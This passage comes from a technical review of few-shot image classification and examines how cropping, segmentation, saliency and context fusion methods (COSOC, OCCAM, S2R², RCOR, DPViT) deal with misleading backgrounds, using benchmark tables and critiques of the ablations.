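However, each step's contribution depends on the order in which the steps are added. When both encoders average over seven crops, COS training adds 2.8 points with one shot but only 0.05 with five. On an ordinary encoder, SOC is no better than plain averaging with one shot and 1.2 points worse with five. The full gain appears only when COS and SOC are used together.

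Luo and colleagues explain that COS teaches the encoder to distinguish objects, and SOC then uses this ability. The toy example is consistent with their explanation, because an encoder that represents scenery strongly would lead SOC to rank the scenery first. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the encoder tested with SOC but without COS started from Exemplar's parameters and the ordinary encoder did not. This difference probably matters little, since starting from Exemplar changed accuracy on whole images by at most 0.3 points for encoders trained with COS.

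SOC closes 37% of the gap between averaged crops and hand-made crops with one shot, and 51% with five. One would expect the better five-shot result if searching for shared content helps. But Luo and colleagues did not test five-shot tasks with the search switched off, so part of the five-shot gain could come from the matching alone, as the one-shot gain must.

The COSOC paper also tested several competing methods with multiple crops. The best of these reached 68.0% with one shot and 84.2% with five on miniImageNet, so COSOC leads by about one point. On tieredImageNet, DeepEMD with the same network scored 74.3% with one shot and 87.0% with five, compared with COSOC's 73.6% and 87.6%. Locating objects this way is competitive with matching patches, but not clearly better. The tasks were all sampled at random, so the results don't show how COSOC would perform when the background changes.

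### Salient objects and activated regions

A program could also look for whatever stands out in each image, without comparing it to other images. Luo and colleagues tried three classical algorithms for detecting these salient regions: RBD, MBD and FT, published between 2009 and 2015. In training, they showed each image either whole or cropped to its salient region, with equal probability. In testing, they cropped the images before giving them to an encoder trained with COS, and averaged over several crops as before.

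| Source of the crops | In training, 1 shot | In training, 5 shots | At test time, 1 shot | At test time, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.67 | 80.22 | 67.23 | 82.79 |
| RBD | 63.24 | 80.45 | 67.03 | 82.57 |
| MBD | 61.50 | 79.12 | 62.98 | 79.56 |
| FT | 62.71 | 80.06 | 64.74 | 80.74 |
| COS in training, SOC at test time | 64.76 | 81.18 | 69.28 | 85.16 |

None of the saliency algorithms improves accuracy when used at test time, and MBD lowers one-shot accuracy by more than four points. When used in training, only RBD improves both one-shot and five-shot accuracy, and its gains are within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues note that the results depended heavily on the cropping threshold, even though they had tuned it.

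Their explanation is that a salient region need not be the labelled object. In a photograph of a man walking a dog, the man may stand out more even though the label is "dog". COS and SOC can avoid this mistake if the other dog photographs don't also show people. However, the comparison is not a fair test of saliency detection in general, because the three algorithms predate modern segmentation.

Another way to locate an object is to use the network's own responses. Zha, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Few-Shot Fine-Grained Recognition With Background Suppression and Foreground Alignment*, applied this to bird species, dog breeds and car models. Their program adds up the channels of the encoder's feature map at each position and marks the positions with above-average totals. It then draws a box around the largest connected region, enlarges that part of the image and runs it through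 the same encoder. During training, it also erases the most strongly activated positions from the input to one of the classifiers, which encourages the network to respond to the whole object rather than only its most distinctive detail.

The method then compares images locally. For each position in the query, it combines the support positions that resemble it, so it can compare a wing with a wing even if the birds face different ways. It adds up the similarities over all positions, for both the original images and the crops. This gave 82.3% accuracy on CUB with one shot.

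Zha and colleagues' ablations are evidence against the claim that an ordinary encoder is enough once the object has been found. Adding the crops to a classifier that compared one vector per image helped only a little, while comparing local features and aligning them helped much more. This makes sense for birds that differ only in the colour of a wing bar, because a single vector for the whole bird can lose such details.

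Poor crops may also explain part of this result. The crops alone did slightly worse than the whole images on all three datasets, which Zha and colleagues attribute to inaccurate boxes at a resolution of 84 × 84 pixels. Their method had particular trouble with small birds far from the centre, and cropping twice did not help. Boxes drawn by people raised its one-shot accuracy on CUB by another 3.7 points. These boxes also clearly improved five existing methods, including prototypical networks, which use one vector per image. Locating the object more accurately therefore helps ordinary classifiers, even if comparing local details helps further.

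### Pointing to the object or segmenting it automatically

Abdali and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP, which already produces good image representations before it receives any task. They kept its ResNet-50 image encoder fixed and trained one linear layer on the support images. Each task had five classes, with one labelled image per class in the main comparison.

The object's location came from one of three methods. A person could draw a box around the object, or point to one pixel on it and let the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outline the object. The third method was fully automatic and used MOVE, a segmentation model that learns without labels. MOVE relies on the fact that a correctly outlined object can be moved elsewhere in an image and still look realistic, whereas a bad outline leaves visible errors.

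The program kept each original support image and added crops of it. For a human-drawn box, it added one crop with a 30-pixel margin on each side. For SAM and MOVE, it added three crops that included 20%, 50% and 80% of the surroundings outside the box, because an automatic outline might miss part of the object.

With human-drawn boxes, accuracy rose by about five points on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and by about two on CUB and a subset of ImageNet. The gains were similar when the classifier could also use 45 unlabelled images. They shrank as the number of labelled images grew, as expected if more examples make the label's meaning clearer. On Pascal VOC, five labelled images with the object marked gave about the same accuracy as eight without marks.

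SAM's crops usually gave somewhat smaller gains than human boxes. MOVE did about as well as the other two on CUB and ImageNet but worse on Pascal VOC, where most images contain several kinds of object and MOVE can easily select the wrong one.

Abdali and colleagues compared these methods with training on the original images alone, not with adding random crops. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more versions of each image, as it did in COSOC. But extra versions alone would not obviously explain why the gain is larger on Pascal VOC, or why MOVE falls behind there. Both results suggest that knowing which object the label refers to also helps.

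They also found that training should not discard the surroundings entirely. Accuracy on CUB fell by nearly half when they trained only on crops. Tight crops made the feature vectors within a class more alike, but they also moved each class's average away from its average for whole images. As a result, a linear layer trained on the crops performed poorly on whole query images. Luo and colleagues had found a similar but milder mismatch for encoders trained on hand-made crops.

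To reduce the mismatch, Abdali and colleagues also cropped the query images using MOVE. They made several crops and used the most confident prediction, unless the classifier was already confident about the whole image. This gave small improvements on all three datasets. It failed when MOVE selected the wrong object, or when the background of a query image resembled another class.

### Separating every object and then choosing one

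The foreground of an image may contain several objects, so a program could segment all of them and then select one to classify. This is close to the aim of object-centric learning, which tries to give each object in a scene its own representation. The usual methods train a network to divide a scene among a set of vectors called slots, without labels that mark the objects.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that general segmentation models already do this separation better. They tested High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), which was trained on 151,000 images, on two sets of artificial scenes. On the more crowded set, with 11 to 23 objects per scene, its masks scored 63.8 for how well they fit the objects, compared with 29.9 for the best slot method. SAM, trained on 11 million images, scored 69.7.

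A well-fitting mask doesn't guarantee a useful representation of what is inside it. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, criticise the field for measuring these two things separately, and propose a task that tests them together. Rubinstein and colleagues addressed usefulness through classification. Their procedure, called OCCAM, needs no training:

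1. HQES or a slot method produces a mask for each object and for the background.
2. For each mask, the program paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to what remains and enlarges the result.
3. CLIP compares each of these pictures with the names of the possible classes.
4. A foreground score selects one picture, and its most likely class becomes the answer.

OCCAM is a zero-shot method, so it gets class names but no support images. Its results are still informative about few-shot classification because they show how much removing the background helps a strong encoder.

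Rubinstein and colleagues used two foreground scores. One is the average uncertainty of five CLIP models, which should be low for a recognisable object. The other, the "class-aided" score, is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct label. It requires knowing that label in advance, and they present it as a way to measure mask quality, not as a practical method.

They tested OCCAM on Waterbirds and on a version of ImageNet-9 in which each object has a background from a different class. They also used ImageNet-D, which contains generated images of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The fourth dataset, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars with misleading backgrounds and secondary objects. The table shows percentage accuracy for a large CLIP model with HQES masks. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this is the accuracy on the combination of object and surroundings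 where the model did worst.

| Dataset | Whole image | Mask chosen by uncertainty | Mask chosen with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

The highest figures all rely on access to the correct label. Without it, a program would still gain a great deal on ImageNet-D and UrbanCars, but only 3.2 points on Waterbirds, and on ImageNet-9 it would do worse than with unaltered images. Choosing the image on which a single CLIP model had the highest confidence lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 78.6%.

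Using the correct label also risks inflating accuracy. On a dataset with two classes, the class-aided score gives the right answer whenever CLIP favours the correct class for at least one of the masks. If CLIP's answers were random for four irrelevant masks, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this on Waterbirds, where true masks of the birds are available. The true masks gave 96.7% accuracy, slightly more than the class-aided choice, which had missed the bird in only five of 100 sampled images. The Waterbirds figure is therefore probably sound, but they did not check the perfect score on UrbanCars in this way.

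The choice of mask is clearly a bottleneck, even though both scores seem accurate on individual regions. On a test built from ImageNet, each would rank a random object above a random background region about 90% of the time. But an image may contain many background regions, and the object has to score higher than all of them. With five background regions and independent errors, it would do so only 59% of the time. The class-aided score misses the object about as often as the other score, but its mistakes reduce accuracy less because they favour regions that lead CLIP to the correct label.

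A few-shot task provides labels for the support images, which OCCAM doesn't use. If the classes have names that CLIP recognizes, a program could legitimately use the class-aided score to choose masks in the support set. It could also replace SOC's random crops with segments and look for the segment that the support images share. Neither option would directly identify the object to choose in a query, but the program could compare every segment of the query with the objects chosen for each class.

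Rubinstein and colleagues also tried giving the mask to AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a mask as an extra input and keeps the background visible. With class-aided masks, AlphaCLIP reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 96.0% for painting the background grey. This is consistent with Aniraj and colleagues' argument for hard masks.

Removing the background can also show how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the uncommon set, and still 8.5 points lower after class-aided masks removed the backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the uncommon photographs are also harder for other reasons, possibly including pose, size or image quality.

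### When every support image has the same background

Segmentation has an advantage over searching for shared content when the support images all show the same background. A segmentation model can separate a fox from snow in a single image, so it doesn't need a second image with a fox on grass for comparison.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses this advantage in ordinary classification. Its method, AutoBackSwap, trains a second network to separate foreground from background, fills in the hole that the object leaves, and pastes objects from other images onto the completed backgrounds. The main classifier trains on these combined images as well as the originals. Roder and Schweighofer report that the method works even if every training image of a class has the same misleading background. The second network needs patch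 labels for a few hundred images, far more than a few-shot task provides, although the labelled images could perhaps come from the base classes.

In a few-shot task with foxes on snow and wolves on grass, the same procedure could produce foxes on grass and wolves on snow. The prototypes would then contain equal amounts of both backgrounds, so the background would no longer favour either class. This requires the program to paste the fox and not something else in the picture. If every photograph labelled "malamute" showed a dog pulling a sledge, good masks would separate the dog from the sledge, but neither the masks nor the shared content would show which one the label referred to. The program would need the name of the class, or a person to point at the dog.

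## The view that background is context to be kept

A program that crops or masks a photo to isolate a fox discards the snow around it and any information the snow held. Some researchers think this removes too much. They want a classifier to represent the object and background separately and then combine them, using the background when the object is unclear and ignoring it when it is misleading.

### What the surroundings add

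Birdwatchers identify species partly by habitat. In *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) give the example of Scott's oriole and the evening grosbeak, which look alike, but the oriole lives in deserts and the grosbeak in woodland. In *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) object to calling such links spurious, because some objects are hard to identify without their surroundings. But they also show that background can mislead, using a photograph of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. A classifier that relied on the snow could mistake the cheetah for a snow leopard.

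Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of habitat by pasting birds onto new backgrounds and adding the resulting images to the training data of two ordinary classifiers. The backgrounds came either from photographs of the same species or from photographs of birds with different habitats. On normal photographs from CUB and NABirds, a larger bird dataset, training with same-species backgrounds gave accuracy 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than training with different-habitat ones. The advantage was 1.4 to 3.1 points when a large black box covered the bird. On birds cut out against plain black, the different-habitat backgrounds gave better accuracy, by about 1.5 to 2.2 points. Habitat therefore helped most when the bird was hard to see, as the argument predicts, but the effects were small.

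Across a wider range of objects, the surroundings seem to matter more. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and tested 35 models on the pieces. Placing the object on a black, white or noisy background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, though part of the drop may be because such pictures look unnatural. Six representative models named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% by chance. So a background often indicates what kind of object to expect, even when it doesn't identify the class.

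### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The standard test of how much a classifier depends on background comes from *Noise or Signal*, in which Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9. This dataset groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The dataset also has seven altered versions.

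| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle over its bounding box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with repeated strips of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class in a fixed order |

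The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the flaws left by pasting should largely cancel out. These flaws lower accuracy even when the new background comes from the right class. A ResNet-50 trained on all the ImageNet images in the nine classes scored 96.3% on the originals and 89.9% on Mixed-Same. It scored 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a background gap of 14.3 points.

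A small gap does not necessarily mean high accuracy on changed backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points but scored 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, hardly more than the other network. Its gap was smaller mainly because it did worse on Mixed-Same (82.3%). Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Neither finer classes nor more images accounted for much of the reduction.

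Classifiers trained on images without objects reached around 40% to 50% accuracy, both on other backgrounds and on the original photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. The backgrounds therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, at least when the classes are as broad as "fish" and "vehicle".

Xiao and colleagues conclude that classifiers need the background for about 35% of images, the share that a classifier gets right in their original form but wrong when the object is on a random background. Some of those errors must occur because the new background misleads the classifier or because the pasting is poor, so the share of images that need their own background is probably lower. In a worst-case test, they searched for a background that would make the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's, and found one for 87.5% of objects.

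Training on Mixed-Rand removes most of the dependence on background. It raised accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 on Mixed-Next, but lowered it on the original images. Advocates of context attribute that loss to discarding the background. Xiao and colleagues accept that background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted, which is consistent with this view. They also found that more accurate ImageNet models tended to be both better at classifying backgrounds alone and less easily misled by them.

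### Segmenting first and combining the predictions

Janouskova and colleagues try to avoid this loss with a method called S2R²:

1. A detector finds the object from a text prompt such as "mushroom", and SAM outlines it. If no single word covers all the classes, the three best guesses of an ordinary classifier serve as prompts.
2. One network learns to classify the object and another learns to classify the background. A third network classifies the whole image, in case segmentation fails.
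3. A small fusion step combines their scores.

The researchers compared several rules for fusing the object network's class scores, z_F, with the background network's, z_B. The simplest reliable rule scales each network's scores so that its confidence better matches its accuracy, then averages the two sets. A more flexible rule computes w_F z_F + w_B z_B, with separate weights for every class, learned from the training images. The weighted rule usually worked better for fungi, where both the object and its surroundings matter.

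The table shows accuracy in per cent on three datasets. FungiTastic contains photographs of fungi, and its figures are averages over species. Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds, with little connection between breed and background. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed always appears against its own background in training and a different one in testing.

| Classifier | FungiTastic | Stanford Dogs | Spawrious |
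|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 43.50 | 88.52 | 38.73 |
| Object | 44.00 | 89.95 | 95.44 |
| Background | 23.76 | 50.79 | 2.42 |
| Object and background | 46.74 | 89.74 | 88.44 |
| Object and whole image | 48.72 | 91.45 | 84.23 |
| Two object classifiers | 48.16 | 91.03 | 96.28 |

Averaging any two networks tends to raise accuracy, so the last row provides a control by combining two copies of the object classifier that differ only in their random starting point. On FungiTastic, adding the background raised the object classifier's accuracy by 2.7 points, but adding a second object classifier raised it by 4.2. Combining the object with the whole image did slightly better than that, but the difference is too small to be sure of. These results don't show that the context itself caused the gains.

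The "background" network also received some information about the object, because the masks used for these results left the object's silhouette visible. On FungiTastic, the visible silhouette roughly doubled the network's accuracy compared with hiding the object behind a rectangle. Its 50.8% accuracy on Stanford Dogs probably reflects the dogs' shapes more than the scenery.

On Spawrious, adding the background lowered the score by 7 points compared with using the object alone, but the combination still scored far higher than the whole-image classifier.

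### Choosing between the object and the whole image

In a later method, RCOR, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, drop the separate background network and let the whole image supply the context. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around possible objects without needing their names and gives each box an "objectness" score w. A classifier then processes each cropped box and the whole image. If its confidence in its best answer is p_k for crop k and p_F for the whole image, RCOR works as follows:

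- Select the crop with the largest w_k p_k.
- Use that crop's answer if w_k p_k > w₁ p_F, where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise use the answer for the whole image.

Suppose a photograph shows a fox on grass, and the fox's box has the highest objectness score, 0.6. If the classifier is 90% confident that the crop shows a fox and 80% confident that the whole image shows a wolf, the rule chooses fox, by 0.54 to 0.48. If the fox is blurred and confidence in its crop drops to 70%, it chooses wolf, by 0.48 to 0.42. Whenever the selected crop has the highest objectness score, as here, both confidences are multiplied by w₁, so the rule chooses the more confident answer. It therefore fails when a misleading background makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

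Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. They did not train either model further for the results below, which show percentage accuracy for the whole image, the selected crop and the fusion, in that order.

| Dataset | Backgrounds | ConvNeXt | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | ordinary | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
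| Hard ImageNet | strongly linked to the class | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon set | unusual for the animal | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that classifiers get wrong | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | controlled, with varied viewpoints | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |

The fusion usually comes close to the better of its two inputs and often exceeds it. On Hard ImageNet, using only the crop lowers accuracy sharply, but the fusion recovers almost all of the loss. The researchers say poor localization kept the fusion from doing better there.

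Much of the improvement on unusual backgrounds may come from how the images are cropped. Classifiers usually receive a central crop of each test image, but the whole-image results above skip this step. Using the central crop raised ConvNeXt to 37.5% on ObjectNet and 76.7% on CounterAnimal, close to the fusion's results, without any attempt to locate the object. On ImageNet-A it gave only 13.8%, so locating the object clearly helped there.

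RCOR also remains vulnerable to strong shortcuts. With a ResNet-50 on a version of Spawrious with slightly weaker links between background and class, accuracy was 80.9% for the whole-image classifier, 96.4% for the object classifier and 91.9% for the fusion of the two.

### Whether context carries over to novel classes

The classifiers in these experiments had learned the test classes, either in training or in large-scale pretraining. In a few-shot task the classes are new, and a link between background and class learned on the base classes need not hold for them. S2R² uses separate weights for each class, which can't transfer because a novel class has none.

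Broader associations, such as water with fish, may carry over to new classes. Bersch and colleagues found background-only errors near the correct class, which suggests that an encoder could use water as evidence for a new kind of fish when the other classes are furniture. Water would be much less useful for telling apart two new kinds of fish. Context should therefore help more in tasks with very different classes than on CUB, where classifiers trained by Nguyen and colleagues identified only about 6% of birds after the birds were painted out. Training with backgrounds can also help an encoder process full scenes, as the hand-cropping study found, but this is different from using the background as evidence for a class.

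The support set provides little information about which backgrounds are typical of a class. Suppose a program can recognise 50 independent background attributes, such as snow or a fence, and each occurs in half of all images regardless of class. With one image from each of two classes, an average of 25 attributes will appear in only one of the images, although none is linked to either class. With five images from each class, some attribute will separate the classes perfectly in only about one task in ten. But on average about 17 attributes will still occur in at least two more images of one class than of the other, and these partial differences also affect a prototype classifier. Five independent images can reveal a very strong link, but five photographs from one trip may provide little more information about typical scenery than one.

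RCOR's fusion rule has no class-specific parameters, so a few-shot classifier could use it. In the toy example with one fox on snow and one wolf on grass, the whole image of a fox on grass favours "wolf" by 2w² − 2f², and a perfect crop favours "fox" by 2f². If confidence depends on the margin in the same way for the whole image and the crop, the fusion rule gives the wrong answer only when w exceeds √2 f, while the whole image alone gives the wrong answer when w exceeds f. Fusion would therefore reduce the damage from a misleading support set but not eliminate it.

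Janouskova and colleagues tested S2R² with between one and 50 training images per class. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, using feature vectors from CLIP or DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and then kept the more confident of two predictions. With DINOv2, object crops were as accurate as whole images on fungi and dogs and clearly more accurate on Hard ImageNet. With CLIP, the crops were more accurate only on dogs. Combining the object with the whole image sometimes improved accuracy, but including a separate background prediction often lowered it. These tests used all the classes of each dataset at once, not 5-way tasks, but they suggest that a background classifier is unreliable when it has few examples.

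### Context from prior knowledge

Defenders of context can reply that the support set need not show where a class usually occurs, because that information is available elsewhere. A person who has never seen an evening grosbeak can read that it lives in woodland. In probabilistic terms, if an object's appearance x and its background b are independent within each class k,

P(k | x, b) ∝ P(k | x) · P(b | k)

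The support images help estimate the first factor, and a field guide or a language model could supply the second.

Several experiments support parts of this reply. When Janouskova and colleagues added recorded habitats to their object classifier for fungi, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2%, but they could learn the links between habitat and species from a large training set of the same species. *CrypticBio* (2025) reports that adding location data significantly improved zero-shot classification of look-alike species. In *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (2024), written descriptions of habitat alone worked better on CUB than descriptions of the birds' appearance. The last two results concern classes without labelled images, so the context had to come from prior knowledge.

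The gains were smaller when Nguyen and colleagues added habitat descriptions to CLIP's text prompts. Zero-shot accuracy on CUB rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on which appearance descriptions they started from. They also report a "few-shot" gain of 4.6 points, but they used 30 images per class, and the gain was for a set of descriptions with which adding the images had lowered CLIP's accuracy.

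Pagé Fortin and Chaib-draa (2019) ran the closest test with one to five images in *Towards Contextual Learning in Few-shot Object Classification*. They cropped each object from a crowded scene and represented its context by the names of the base-class objects around it. They turned each name into a word vector learned from Wikipedia, so that names with related meanings had similar vectors. The model combined this context with the object's features in both the support images and the queries. It could also use the name of the novel class to select the relevant surrounding objects. For a cat's paw photographed in a bathroom, for example, it should ignore the bathroom.

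The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5-way tasks from Visual Genome, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Information used | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 52.23 | 69.37 |
| Object and class name | 62.50 | 72.07 |
| Object and surrounding objects | 61.20 | 76.66 |
| Object, class name and surrounding objects | 69.10 | 76.63 |
| The same, with surrounding objects weighted by relevance to the class name | 71.54 | 78.50 |

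Context added 9.0 points with one shot even without the class name, so a single scene can be informative on average, although any one scene may be unusual. Using the class name to judge relevance added another 2.4 points with one shot and 1.9 with five, which is direct evidence that prior knowledge can help a model select context for novel classes.

However, people had labelled the surrounding objects in both the query and support images, so the model did not have to recognise them. The context also consisted only of other objects, not scenery such as snow. When Pagé Fortin and Chaib-draa replaced half of the context labels at random, their model still beat the versions without context. But random labels, unlike the conflicting attributes in FewSTAB, don't systematically favour a wrong class. A harder test would use FewSTAB's tasks, require the model to recognise context from the pixels,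 and take the links between class and habitat from an outside source.

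## Whether the parts or the masks do the separating

DPViT combines a part dictionary, rough masks and a student network that trains on images with the background dimmed. If it outperforms an older model, the reason could be any of these components, its encoder or its pretraining. Bhatt and colleagues switched off some of the components one at a time, so their results allow a rough estimate of what each of those contributes. Other researchers have measured how well discovered parts match real objects, though not on few-shot tasks.

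### Few-shot accuracy with and without masks

The best-matched comparison is between DPViT at the end of its first training stage and SMKD, a 2023 few-shot method that trains a vision transformer of the same size with the same iBOT objective but without a part dictionary. The "masked" in SMKD's full name (supervised masked knowledge distillation) refers to hiding image patches, not to object masks. The table shows accuracy in per cent on miniImageNet.

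| Model after the first stage | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| SMKD, with neither parts nor object masks | 60.93 | 80.38 |
| Parts | 61.24 | 81.12 |
| Parts and masks | 62.81 | 83.25 |
| Parts, masks and penalties on the part vectors | 62.15 | 82.95 |

Adding parts raised accuracy by 0.3 points with one shot and 0.7 with five. Adding masks then raised it by another 1.6 and 2.1 points. Bhatt and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and the gain from parts is small enough to be chance. The gain from masks is probably real, but they report it only for a model that already has parts.

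After both training stages, masks still helped by a similar amount. Bhatt and colleagues varied the share of training images that had a mask:

| Training images with a mask | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3 | 88.1 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 73.7 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 73.8 | 89.8 |

The DPViT paper emphasises that the model does about as well with masks for 10% of the images as with masks for all of them, with differences of 0.9 and 1.2 points. But the differences between masks for 10% and no masks at all are even smaller, at 0.6 and 0.5 points, so by the same standard the model with 10% does about as well as the one with none. The table better supports the claim that masks for half of the images are enough.

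The row without masks also helps isolate the effect of the other components. Setting the weight of the mask loss to zero leaves the penalties and the second training stage in place, yet this model scored only 0.15 and 0.5 points more than a vision transformer with parts and none of DPViT's additional losses (72.15% and 87.61%). The gain is probably small because nothing ties the foreground map to the object without masks, so the student may receive an image with the wrong regions dimmed.

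The table below compares the fully trained models, in per cent.

| Model | miniImageNet, 1 / 5 shots | tieredImageNet, 1 / 5 shots | FC100, 1 / 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMKD | 74.28 / 88.82 | 78.83 / 91.02 | 50.38 / 68.37 |
| Vision transformer with parts | 72.15 / 87.61 | 78.03 / 89.08 | 48.92 / 67.75 |
| DPViT | 73.81 / 89.85 | 79.32 / 91.92 | 50.75 / 68.80 |

The transformer with parts but no masks does worse than SMKD in every column. DPViT beats SMKD in five of the six, but by at most one point, and only its five-shot leads on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet are well outside the margins of error. Masks therefore bring the part-based model up to the level of a good model that has neither parts nor masks. The dictionary may not be the cause of the deficit without masks, because SMKD also differs in its second stage, where it learns from images with hidden patches.

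Dictionary size mattered about as much as the masks did. With two thirds of the parts reserved for the foreground, accuracy was 72.2% and 88.1% with 32 parts, 73.8% and 89.3% with 64, and 72.2% and 87.4% with 128. This is some evidence that the dictionary does more than encode the information in the masks, since a single foreground vector could fit them equally well. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 64 parts to the greater computational complexity of the distance maps, but that does not explain why accuracy fell.

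They also tested models trained on miniImageNet on CUB, a dataset of bird images, and presented the results as evidence that using parts and removing incidental correlations help with transfer. DPViT reached 77.1%, compared with 72.1% for SUN, a vision transformer without parts, and 68.8% for ConstellationNet. But ConstellationNet scored about the same as MixtFSL (68.7%), which has no parts, and DPViT differs from SUN in its pretraining as well as in its parts and masks. The test also doesn't control the backgrounds, so DPViT's higher score could come from better bird features rather than less reliance on the background.

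### What the background gaps compare

Bhatt and colleagues' most direct evidence about backgrounds is the background gap on ImageNet-9, which is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet | 84.9 | 72.2 | 50.3 | 21.9 |
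| Concept Transformer | 85.5 | 73.1 | 51.5 | 21.6 |
| ConstellationNet | 92.7 | 86.1 | 69.2 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Vision transformer with parts | 97.2 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 9.8 |
| DPViT | 98.5 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 5.9 |

(The two accuracies for ConstellationNet differ by 16.9 points, not 17.1, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

The table doesn't establish the conclusion that Bhatt and colleagues draw from ConstellationNet's result, that part-based models suffer more from background correlations than ordinary networks do. ConstellationNet normally uses ResNet-12, a much smaller network than ResNet-50, and they report no result for ResNet-12 without parts. The vision transformer with parts has a smaller gap than ResNet-50, which would suggest the opposite conclusion if the encoder and pretraining didn't matter.

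The first two rows are closer to a controlled test of parts. Concept Transformer is a part-based method from 2022 that normally learns from labelled attributes. Bhatt and colleagues trained it without the attributes, using the same pretrained vision transformer as in the first row. The gap changed by only 0.3 points, so the parts made no noticeable difference. However, both models did surprisingly badly even on the original images. Aniraj and colleagues list 97.9% for a larger vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and its size is unlikely to explain the 13-point difference in accuracy. Whatever limited these two models could also have hidden an effect of the parts.

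A second set of results shows the contribution of the student that receives a dimmed background.

| Losses in the second stage | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 98.1 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 8.8 |
| With agreement on the image's category | 98.5 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 5.9 |
| With agreement on the foreground map as well | 98.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 5.9 |

If these models all had the full first stage, as the description of the ablation implies, using masks in that stage lowered the gap only from 9.8 to 8.8 points. That difference could be chance, because each test set has 4,050 images, which gives an accuracy near 82% a sampling margin of about 1.2 points. The student lowered the gap by another 2.9 points, but this is partly due to the masks too, because the student needs a foreground map and DPViT gets its map from training with masks. Bhatt and colleagues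 did not try dimming the background with a mask from the extractor, which could be done without a part dictionary.

The student raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 4.8 points and on Mixed-Same by 1.9. The gain on Mixed-Same can't come from ignoring misleading backgrounds, because its backgrounds belong to the right class. It may come from training on isolated objects, which resemble the pasted objects in the test. The gap between the two accuracies is useful because it subtracts any improvement that the test sets share.

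DPViT's gap of 5.9 points is unremarkable by itself, because the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had almost the same gap (6.0) without parts or masks. DPViT's higher accuracy on Mixed-Rand (87.5% against 76.3%) is better evidence that it recognises objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

#### The masks and the test images

Bhatt and colleagues report that DPViT's training masks came from an extractor similar to the one used to build ImageNet-9. If so, the masks and the test images may contain the same mistakes. Suppose both extractors tend to include the perch when they outline a bird. The perch would then appear with the bird in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and DPViT would have learned to treat it as foreground. The model could therefore rely on perches without widening its background gap.

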